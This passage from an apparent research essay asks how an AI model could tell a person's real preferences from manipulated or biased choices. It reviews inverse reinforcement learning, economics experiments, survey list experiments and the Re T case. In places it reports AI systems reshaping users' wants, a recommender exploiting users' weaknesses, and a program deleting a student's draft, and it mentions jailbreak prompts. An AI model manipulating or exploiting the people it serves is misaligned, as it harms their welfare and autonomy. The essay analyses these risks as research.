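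Now suppose that all four funds are on one list, and that she takes the first one that is good enough for her. Only A and C are good enough, so she chooses whichever of them comes first. The assistant can't learn from any order which of the two she likes better, so it can't find the best order. Even when an observer knows the planner, more than one reward function can fit all the behaviour.

Benkert and Netzer prove that, in general, observing a person's choices under enough frames can identify the best frame only if it could also identify the person's preferences. For some ways of choosing, an observer cannot even rule out any frame as worse than another. This happens when each new frame completely replaces the effect of the last one, as it does for people who always accept the default.

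Even when the data could in principle be sufficient, collecting them may be impractical. Two or three frames are enough in the example with two pages. For some other decision processes, the number of frames needed grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. A neutral frame would avoid the problem, for example if the assistant could ask Maria to choose with no default, but a list has no neutral frame because its options always appear in some order.

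### Is there a rational person underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to economists' attempts to correct choices for mistakes by reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is little evidence that any such agent exists. An assistant that subtracted the effects of Maria's moods, habits and lapses of attention might find no preferences left to recover.

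Bernheim (2009) had defended a way of avoiding this assumption before they made the objection. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues for defining welfare directly in terms of choice, because claims about people's underlying objectives may be impossible to verify. The rule he proposed with Rangel defines welfare this way as long as the analyst deletes no choices. Some deletions also don't require assuming an inner agent. If Maria bought a fund with a 2% fee because she misread it as 0.2%, the assistant can discount the purchase using only facts about the fee and her beliefs. If she bought it because her nephew made her feel guilty, discounting it requires a view about how much guilt should count, and the objection has more force.

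Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another reply. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. He argues that correcting preferences makes sense as a matter of structural rationality and does not require an inner rational agent. On this view, the assistant could say that Maria's two answers conflict, given that her reasons were the same each time, without claiming that an inner Maria has already resolved the conflict. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it may not tell the assistant what to do, because Maria could make her attitudes consistent by deciding either that fees matter more or that helping her nephew does.

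The objection matters most for followers, the people whose choices change with the frame. Goldin and Reck define a person's preference as the option that better serves their objectives, and their estimates for followers assume that each one has such a preference. They acknowledge that some researchers think inconsistent choosers have no preference that should count. Anyone who agrees can still accept the 77.7% figure and ignore the later estimates.

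### When the frame is manipulative

Manipulators rarely assign frames at random. Suppose 80% of a seller's keen clients would buy his fund whichever brochure they saw, and 20% of his other clients would. He gives the keen clients a flattering brochure and the others a plain one. Sales are then 80% with the flattering brochure and 20% with the plain one, so the formula implies that the flattering brochure swayed 60% of clients, even though it swayed nobody. The same error would arise if a nephew visited his aunt when she already felt like investing.

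Contrarians are also more common under social pressure. Few employees would refuse a pension just because their employer enrolled them, but some people resist a relative who pressures them. If Maria's assistant pooled data from many families, it could not assume that a nephew's presence makes everyone more willing to buy.

The most serious problem is influence that is present in both frames. Suppose a seller falsely tells 1,000 clients that a fund cannot lose money, and each client is randomly shown the fees either in small print or at the top of the page. Of these clients, 200 want the fund and would buy it without the lie, 300 buy only because of the lie, 200 buy only when the fees are in small print, and 300 never buy. So 50% buy when the fees are at the top and 70% when they are in small print. By the formula, 80% of clients are consistent and 62.5% of those want the fund. The true figure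 is 25%, but the formula also counts the 300 deceived clients as wanting it. To correct this, an observer needs choices from a setting that the seller didn't control. The same problem arises if the seller has changed what clients want and the change lasts in every setting.

The share of people who flip doesn't measure manipulation either. The pension firm's default changed what more than a third of its new employees did, but that share doesn't show whether the firm was exploiting them or helping them to save.

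The formula was designed for groups, but a choice against the frame can also be evidence of one person's preference. If Maria refused the fund while her nephew was urging her to buy it, or bought it when she was alone with the fees at the top of the page, the assistant would have good reason to believe that her choice reflected her preference, provided she is not a contrarian and nobody had deceived her in both settings. A choice that follows the frame is harder to interpret. At the pension firm, about 43% of the employees who took part under automatic enrolment were followers, and their choice did not distinguish them from colleagues who would have signed up anyway.

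Maria made the choice the frame encouraged both times, agreeing beside her nephew and refusing when the fees were prominent. She is therefore one of the people whose choices change with the frame, and the formula cannot estimate their preferences without a further assumption. Even a good estimate would give the assistant only the proportion of that group who want the fund, and the assistant would still have to find out whether Maria wants it.

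## Can a learning system estimate biases and preferences together?

Benkert and Netzer's observer already knows how a person chooses, but Maria's assistant doesn't. It could try to estimate her preferences and biases together by searching for the combination that best explains everything it has seen her do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means this cannot work without further assumptions, so machine-learning researchers have each had to assume something about how people's choices depart from their preferences. Most of their models describe a person choosing without anyone trying to influence the outcome.

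### Random mistakes and systematic ones

To infer a reward function from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning requires a behavioural model, a rule for what a person with given wants would do. It plays the part of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. The simplest rule is that people always pick the best option, but then a single slip would contradict it. Most programs instead assume that people choose better options more often, with random noise. In the usual version, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone buys a fund instead of declining it is

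P(buy) = e^(βb) / (e^(βb) + e^(βd))

Here *b* and *d* are the values of buying and declining, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If β is 0, the choice is random. If β is 1, the person buys 73% of the time when buying is worth 1 more than declining, and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more. The program uses this rule to search for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

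This works when mistakes are random, because people still choose the better option most of the time. It fails when the mistakes all favor the same option. Suppose Maria dislikes expensive funds but overlooks small print. Of ten similar offers, she accepts the eight with the fees in small print and declines the two with the fees at the top. With β at 1, the best fit to an 80% acceptance rate makes buying worth about 1.4 more than declining (the natural logarithm of 80/20), although she would have declined all ten if she had noticed the fees. A thousand offers in the same proportions would give the same wrong estimate with more confidence. Whoever designs the pages can also change the estimate without changing Maria's preferences. If 19 offers in 20 used small print, buying would appear to be worth about 2.9 more than declining.

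Allowing for a bias helps a system learn someone's preferences only if it is the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the missed deadline to a bias toward short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

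### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers preferences and biases together. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 on day 30.

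The program observes simulated people walking around a grid to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. Her route is odd if she wanted donuts all along, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she set out for the cafe without foreseeing the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

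Evans and colleagues had the program compare many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, impatience, foresight and random noise. It starts by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely, then gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the observed route. In one test, two of a person's three trips ended at a donut shop and one at the cafe. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise.

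Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is not a clear majority in so small a sample. Their other experiments support the approach better. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the routes. Another 71 people without this evidence more often suggested false beliefs or simple preferences, for example that Alice didn't know the nearer donut shop was open. The program's three most probable explanations matched theirs.

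These results depend on a list of possible biases that the researchers supplied. Their accuracy is also judged against human opinion, a standard that Evans and colleagues hope to replace. Agreement with people shows that the program has captured their shared normative assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct.

The program also cannot represent someone who profits from a bias. Suppose the donut company knew about Alice's weakness and opened a branch on her route to exploit it. She would take the same path as if the branch were there by chance, so the program would produce the same result. It would correctly treat her donut purchases as weak evidence of what she wants, but it could not detect that the company was exploiting her.

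### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could discover biases without being given a list of them. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, and adjusted the network and the estimated rewards until together they reproduced the person's behaviour. The simulated people moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Half of the twelve kinds had added random noise, and the kinds included impatient, short-sighted and overconfident people.

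The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which the person has the opposite preferences and plans against them, so the researchers tried two additions. In one, they assumed that people are nearly rational, and started with a network that plans well before adjusting it. In the other, they gave the program the person's preferences for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so that it could learn the biases from those and apply them to the rest.

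The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an AI would earn for these people by acting on what each method inferred.

| Method | Average over the twelve kinds of person |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume rationality with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn biases, starting from a nearly rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn biases from tasks where the wants are known | 89.5% |
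| Learn biases without either addition | 2.6% |

The failure in the last row would have been easy to miss, because that version predicted behaviour well. On new grids it correctly predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that began with a nearly rational planner. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was almost useless for serving anybody.

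Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For a perfectly rational person, the exact calculation earned 98.1% of the possible reward and their learning methods earned about 87%. But the exact calculation averaged only 71.9% over all twelve kinds of person, because it did very badly with several of those who make random mistakes. Its advantage therefore holds mainly for people who make few such mistakes.

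If the nephew were present in every task from which Maria's assistant learned, this method would treat his influence as part of how she plans. The assistant might be able to separate the two using tasks where it knows what she wants. For example, if it were sure that Maria wants the lowest price for identical goods, it could compare how well she achieves this with and without him. Shah and colleagues did not test such a comparison, and their program would tend to miss a difference because it assumes that she plans the same way each time.

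### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of Maria will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what her assistant infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how much to invest. Whatever choices a program has observed, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as its model assumes but whose preferences it would get badly wrong. In the proof, this person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the observed actions and hardly at all elsewhere.

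Encouragingly, if behaviour satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity, the average error in the inferred preferences is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the assumed model of behaviour. Roughly, the condition rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla but would switch to vanilla if chocolate became better. Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, where the program had to infer the location of the landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimated location became more accurate as the researchers brought the assumed model closer to how people actually played.

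Hong and colleagues think the bad case is unlikely in practice because it needs such an adversarial construction. That is less reassuring about manipulation than about ordinary biases, because a manipulator might try to create the bad case deliberately. Someone who knew which of Maria's choices her assistant recorded would have a reason to influence only those. The theorem does not show that a real manipulator could do this precisely enough.

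Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action identically. For the standard noisy models, they prove that if actual behaviour differs even slightly from assumed behaviour, a learning system cannot guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions. If the system makes any mistake about how much a person discounts the future, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. A mistake about β is harmless because it changes how strong the person's wants appear but not their order.

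A small error in the assumed discount rate can badly distort an estimate of someone's preferences. Suppose a program assumes that Maria values a point next year at 0.91 points today. By that assumption, a gain of 91 million points now and a loss of 100 million next year cancel out. The program could add both to its estimate of what she wants without changing the behaviour it predicts, so her behaviour gives it no reason to leave them out. If she really values next year's points at 0.90, the pair is worth a million points to her today, enough to outweigh everything else in the estimate.

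A program that avoided such huge, pointless terms would avoid this particular problem, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the true one remains among them. Their theorems concern what a program can guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numbers in a reward function, since two functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. In a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they conclude that nobody can realistically eliminate these errors, except possibly in very narrow domains. Choosing between index funds for Maria might be a narrow enough task for an assistant, but managing her whole life would not be.

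### What the feedback leaves out

The assistant may also fail to record something that affected Maria's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies how chatbot developers turn people's comparisons of replies into a score for each reply. Hidden context could be the judge's identity, the instructions they received, or a bias that affected their judgement. A frame would also count, as would the presence of a nephew in the room.

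They prove that the standard method then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins, ignoring how much each choice matters. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 20. Showing it gains users an average of 3.2 points, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

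When there are only two options, the one a person chooses more often wins. If the nephew was present for six of Maria's ten recorded choices and she followed him each time, the assistant would learn that she prefers the fund, however much it costs her. Even unlimited data would not solve the problem in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone. A manipulator could also bypass Maria and influence the data directly, since people can gain under Borda count by misreporting their own preferences.

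A partial remedy is to train the program to give each option a range of values instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the feedback. In a test on human judgements of chatbot replies, some people had judged how helpful the replies were and others how harmless. When the program learned from the helpfulness judgements alone, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness judgements alone and 53% for the two sets combined without labels showing which was which.

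A system can also use the ranges to be cautious. The researchers collected pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard program trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version that judged each reply by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Maria's assistant could likewise avoid buying anything whose value to her seems to vary widely, without knowing why.

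A wide range could come from her nephew's presence, her moods or a change in the fund's fees, so it doesn't identify the missing information. If the assistant started recording who was present, it would learn one score for the fund when the nephew is there and another when he isn't, but it would still have to decide which to trust.

### When the system itself changes the person

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the influencer is the AI system itself. They say the system has influenced a person's reward function if that function would have developed differently had the system done nothing. By this definition, both teaching someone to read a fee table and tricking them into ignoring it count as influence.

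The definition also treats everyone else's influence as natural. Suppose the nephew would have persuaded Maria to want the fund if her assistant had done nothing. Her wanting it would then count as part of her natural development, and a warning from the assistant about the fees would count as influence. An assistant that avoided interfering in this sense would leave the nephew's interference in place.

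Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing wants an AI should serve, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. An AI that serves a person's initial wants might push someone who longs to be a poet into a life he would come to hate. An AI that serves whatever the person wants at the end has an incentive to change those wants. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbot training resembles this second case, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them. The most cautious proposal allows only actions that score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In the example of Bob, who might or might not become a conspiracy theorist, the only option that meets this standard is doing nothing.

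Limiting how far ahead the system plans is also only a partial solution. It prevents manipulation that takes many steps, but it can encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and later loses the site its readers' trust.

Work from 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for people who are still learning, and *Constructive Alignment* replaces inaction with a chosen reference policy. An assistant using these ideas could better account for Maria's mistakes and its own effect on her, but it would need other evidence to find out whether her nephew was exploiting her.

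### What a system can do with a list of weaknesses

Knowing someone's biases can make their preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person who could reach either of two rewards by passing close to a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

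But a system that knows a person's weaknesses can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to users' preferences, such as genre and story, and five that work on their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The distance Δ_R measures how far a video is from what a user likes, and Δ_p how far it is from the tricks that work best on that user. The simulation then uses two formulas:

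P(user watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

user's reward for watching = 10 − 100Δ_R²

Across 150 simulated users, a system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses and aimed only to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time on average. It gave users an average reward of about −2.4, where 0 represents doing something else with the time. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got videos watched about 46% of the time and gave users an average reward of about +3.

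Much of this result follows from the formulas. They assume that users' weaknesses make them watch more but never add to their enjoyment, so a system that maximizes views will often choose a more compulsive video over a better match. The negative average also depends on the arbitrary choice to make the best possible video worth 10 to the user. If it had been worth 20, the average would have been positive, though the comparison with the other system would still have raised the same concern. For evidence from real users, Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some people clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted.

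Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour. In their simulation, a view-seeking system that initially knew only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. However, the systems that scored −2.4 and +3 had the same information about users and differed only in their goals, so the gap between their scores supports giving a system the right goal at least as much as it supports limiting what the system knows about users.

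The simulation also suggests where to look for evidence of exploitation. Knowing only that users finished 77% of their videos, someone would probably think the service was good, but if they could also see the other videos available each day, they could check whether the recommended ones matched users' weaknesses unusually closely. Chance alone would not produce such a match, although an honest service might, if the people who like thrillers are also the ones who can't resist cliffhangers. Maria's assistant could similarly check whether a seller puts fees in small print mainly when they are high, or whether her nephew tends to bring up the fund when she is tired.

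## What does it show when a choice changes with who is present?

When a choice changes with who is in the room, as Maria's does when her nephew is there, the person present is a possible influencer. An observer therefore knows whom to suspect before seeing the results, and can check whether the change favours that person. If the choice changes with its wording instead, the observer still has to find out who, if anyone, picked the words.

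An observer can also easily vary who is present, asking someone the same question when she is alone, beside the relative suspected of manipulating her, and beside another relative who gains nothing from her choice. If she gives way only to the relative who profits, general politeness is a poor explanation. Economists, survey researchers and lawyers have all made such comparisons.

### Husbands, wives and a day's wages

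Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 146 married couples at a rural bank in the Philippines. Each spouse received 200 pesos, about a day's wage, and could deposit it in their own account, their spouse's account or a joint account, or take a clothing voucher that only they could use.

Ashraf randomly assigned the couples to three settings. In one, husband and wife sat in separate rooms, and neither knew what the other was doing or whether the other had received any money. In another, they sat in the same room and chose without talking, knowing they would see each other's choices afterwards. In the third, they had to discuss each decision before making it.

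| | Own account | Spouse's or joint account | Clothing voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, in private | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Men, in view of their wives | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Men, after talking | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Women, in private | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| Women, in view of their husbands | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Women, after talking | 52% | 20% | 28% |

Each couple experienced only one setting, so the table can't show whether any individual man would change his choice. But the share of men who took the voucher was 33 percentage points higher when their wives could see. If that difference holds beyond these small groups of about 50, at least 33% of men would choose differently depending on whether their wives could see.

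Ashraf attributes this pattern to the local custom of husbands handing their earnings to their wives, who manage the household's money. A man who can hide 200 pesos saves it for himself. If his wife is going to find out, he has reason to take a voucher instead, because she can't easily undo it, while any savings will probably end up in the household budget. But once she has told him what she wants, taking the voucher means openly defying her. The shift to vouchers was concentrated among men whose wives controlled savings decisions. Women whose husbands controlled those decisions behaved much as these men did, so who controls the savings seems to matter more than the person's sex.

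These results complicate the idea of comparing the change with the suspect's interest. The wives' presence alone moved men towards vouchers, which did the wives no good. An observer who looked only for changes that benefited the wife would have missed her effect on her husband. The men were probably trying to keep the money out of the household budget, so it would also have been a mistake to conclude that they liked clothes more when their wives were nearby.

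Talking moved money towards the wives, but less than Ashraf suggests. She writes that it made the majority of men pay into their wives' accounts, but the share in her figures is 38%. The overall difference between men's choices in private and after talking could also be due to chance (p = 0.11). Research staff noted that some wives told their husbands to remember that they had a family, or repeated a child's name until the husband decided. That could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder of something he cared about, and his choice would look the same either way.

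### Paying to keep relatives from knowing

*Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2015) tested whether people would give up income to hide it from relatives and neighbours. Each participant, in 26 villages in western Kenya, received either 80 or 180 shillings (about $1.05 or $2.35). Participants could keep the money or invest some of it, and the investment had an even chance of growing fivefold or disappearing. Everyone knew that half the people in the room had received the larger sum, but not who they were.

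Some participants had to announce at the end how much they had invested and whether it had paid off. Anyone who had received 180 shillings could still hide the extra 100 by investing no more than 80, because they would then look like someone who had received only 80. Each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average, so a woman who invested 80 instead of 100 to hide the money gave up 30 shillings of expected income.

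Among women with the larger sum, those who faced an announcement were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less. The difference was about 42 points for women with close relatives in the room. A husband's presence had no comparable effect, and the men's investments did not change significantly. Jakiela and Ozier did not choose whose relatives attended, so women with family present may have differed in other ways. However, relatives who lived in the village but stayed away did not have the same effect.

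Other participants could avoid the announcement by paying a randomly chosen price of 10 to 60 shillings. Of those who could afford it, 30% paid, giving up an average of 15% of their earnings. Shyness is an unlikely reason, because anyone could ask a member of the research team to make the announcement for them.

A person who gives up money to choose in private, or to keep the result private, shows that she prefers privacy. That preference is a better reason to trust her private choice than the fact that her public one was different. But it doesn't show that her relatives were manipulating her. They may simply ask for help openly, and Jakiela and Ozier note that sharing between households helps poor villages cope with hard times.

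### Opinions that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Someone who does this knows what she wants and decides to hide it, so her deliberation is intact, as it is in many cases of coercion. Political scientists worry about preference falsification when they survey people in repressive states, where an honest answer might bring punishment.

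A list experiment is one way to look for concealed opinions. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's popularity real?*, a 2015 policy memo on Russian surveys, explains the method with an American example. Researchers gave some people a list of three events, such as a rise in the petrol tax, and asked how many would make them angry, but not which ones. Others received the same list with one addition, a Black family moving in next door. In the South, the average count was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the long one. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.42 implies that the added event would anger 42% of Southerners, although no individual had to admit it.

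Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe how they applied the method to Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, Russians who saw the names of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Those who saw the same names plus Putin's supported 1.92. The estimate of his support was therefore

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When interviewers asked Russians directly, 86% said they supported Putin. Estimates from indirect list questions were not statistically different, which suggested that few people were lying. In surveys from late 2020 to mid-2021, however, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points lower than the direct answers. Taken at face value, this meant that many Russians had started to hide their opposition.

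Another possibility was that people undercount when a list is longer, whatever the extra item is, which would make anyone added to the list look less popular. To test for this "artificial deflation", Frye and colleagues also added figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

| Survey and added name | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
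|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| March 2015, Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021, Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021, Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2022, Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022, Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The lists lowered Castro's support about as much as Putin's. In June 2022, Frye and colleagues also tried lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", instead of politicians' names. With these lists, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. If the method lowers both men's figures equally, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives the share of people falsely claiming to support Putin. That share is 7% with the lists of names and slightly below zero with the lists of statements. Each list estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so neither share is clearly different from zero.

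Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment. Support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was around 20% in both the lists and the direct questions. If lists understate everyone's support, more people must have supported him than were willing to say so when asked directly.

Lists can also err in the other direction, because they don't hide everyone's answer. Someone who supports none of the politicians can say so only by answering zero, which reveals that they don't support Putin. PONARS Eurasia reports that about a third of the people who saw Putin's name in January 2015 said they supported exactly one politician on the list. If all of them actually supported nobody, his support would have been about 45%. This is implausible, according to the memo, since many of them probably supported Putin and no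 one else.

A check like the placebo names is useful in any comparison between public and private answers, because the method of getting a private answer is itself a frame and can change what people say even when they have nothing to hide. Someone who questions a person with and without a relative present should include a question in which the relative has no stake. If the answer to that question changes just as much as the others, the relative's interest is probably not the cause. Lists can't be used to assess a single person, because they yield only a percentage for a group.

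### A refusal after a visit

English courts have considered the same kind of evidence in cases of undue influence, meaning pressure or an abuse of trust that overpowers a person's will. A leading medical example is the Court of Appeal's *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992). T, who was 20 and pregnant, was in hospital after a car accident. She refused blood transfusions after meeting with her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness, although T did not belong to that faith.

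As The Independent's *Law Report* recounts, T's baby was stillborn and T lost consciousness. Her father and the baby's father asked the court whether doctors could lawfully give her blood. The first judge found that she had been capable of deciding but that her refusal did not cover the emergency. The Court of Appeal also allowed the transfusion. It concluded that she had not been fit to decide, that her refusal did not extend to such an extreme situation, and that her mother's influence would have made the refusal invalid anyway.

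The timing of T's refusal was suggestive, but it was only part of the evidence. According to The Independent, her father's barrister also argued that doctors had misled her about the availability of substitutes for blood. She might therefore have refused because of a false belief about the alternatives, whether or not her mother encouraged her. The mother presumably believed that she was protecting T, so an observer who looked only for financial gain, such as a seller's commission, would have had no reason to suspect her.

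Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, held that adults may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for no reason at all, so a court cannot disregard a refusal just because it is strange or inconsistent. Relatives may also argue their case forcefully. The question for him was whether the patient meant what she said, or was only saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because persuasion had left her unable to decide for herself.

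A patient who refuses to avoid conflict still has her own preference but is hiding it, as in Kuran's account. One who can no longer decide for herself may have no preference of her own to report. The hardest case to classify is a patient who refuses in order to satisfy someone else, because people often sincerely want to do things for those they love.

A later English case shows how much proof a court can require. A man had withdrawn his consent to the posthumous use of his sperm, and his widow argued that he did so because of pressure from the clinic treating them. The courts held that pressure would invalidate the withdrawal only if it had overborne his will. They did not find that it had, so the withdrawal stood.

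Such standards also put a burden on whoever receives the decision. In *Re T*, the health authorities' barrister said it was not a hospital's job to examine what lay behind a competent patient's signed refusal. After Lord Donaldson set out guidelines for doctors, The Independent quoted a critic who complained that doctors would now have to investigate their patients as well as care for them.

Lawyers who draw up wills use a simpler precaution and interview the client without the relatives who hope to inherit. This provides the comparison that was missing in T's case, because nobody could ask her again by the time the dispute reached court. Even in private, though, the client may give the same answer she would have given in front of a relative if he will see the document later or ask about it on the way home.

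Ashraf accounted for this problem by giving each participant a one-in-nine chance of drawing an outcome from a hat instead of getting what they had chosen. A husband whose wife later discovered his secret deposit could therefore blame the draw. A lawyer could similarly protect a client by giving them a harmless explanation for an unwelcome decision, such as that the lawyer had advised against the gift.

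### When the private choice is not the truer one

People have many innocent reasons to choose differently when others are present. They order a modest meal because someone else is paying, give more to charity because they would be ashamed to look stingy, or buy from a friend because they are fond of him. Most of these motives push choices towards what the other person wants, so a change in that direction is much weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems.

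The earlier rule that each flip in a suspect's favour doubles the odds of manipulation applies when innocent flips favour him half the time. If courtesy and affection make 90% of innocent flips favour him, each flip in his favour multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Even three in a row, if independent, would multiply the odds by less than 1.4.

A companion can also bring information. A daughter who used to work for an insurer may notice an exclusion her father missed, and he would be wise to follow her advice when she is there. If he has the same information and still chooses differently when he is alone, his choice in her presence may reflect affection, pressure or trust in her judgement.

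Sometimes people want company because it changes what they do. Someone trying to drink less may ask a friend to come to a party, knowing that he would order another drink if he went alone. The choice he would make alone is the one he is trying to avoid. Similarly, most of the husbands in Ashraf's surveys said they let their wives hold the family's income because they would spend it if they held it themselves. One called himself "very impulsive when it comes to spending my money".

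By that account, the secret deposits were lapses from an arrangement the men supported. Yet only a quarter of the men took the voucher when they could choose privately, and more than half saved the money in their own names. This looks more like a wish to have some money outside their wives' control than a failure of self-control. On a separate question, though, half the men in the private setting preferred cash to any of the deposits on offer, which partly supports the husbands' story. The experiment doesn't settle which of these wishes should count for more, and some men may have had both.

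A better test is to ask the person, away from everyone with an interest in the answer, which setting she wants to decide in next time. The drinker who invites his friend wants the choice he makes in front of him to count. The Kenyan women who accepted lower returns to hide their money, and the participants who paid to avoid an announcement, wanted their private choices to count. This test can also mislead, because people may seek privacy to give in to temptation, and a skilled manipulator may persuade someone that she always decides better with him beside her.

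Talking to someone in private is most useful when she is being coerced, because she still has her own preference to report. Even then, she may not report it if she doesn't believe the conversation is confidential, or if she expects to still be under threat when she goes home.

If somebody has changed what the person wants, she may give the same answer in both settings. PONARS Eurasia notes about its own results that people who sincerely support Putin may do so because of biased media coverage. Later survey experiments in Russia found that telling people how popular Putin was could change their support for him, and list experiments suggested the change was genuine. A confidential interview with those respondents would have recorded their new opinion accurately without revealing that anyone had influenced it.

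## Can a manipulated preference be consistent?

A nephew who steers Maria by hiding the fees has to hide them every time she decides. If he instead changes what she wants, he has to succeed only once, and tests for inconsistent choices will not detect his influence.

### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

A person's choices can be consistent even when they start from something unrelated to what the person wants. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. As in Armstrong's imagined chocolate sale, the students said whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for each product, and then named the most they would pay. Some of the sales were real, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

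Students with digits above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The table shows the average offers of the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
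| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

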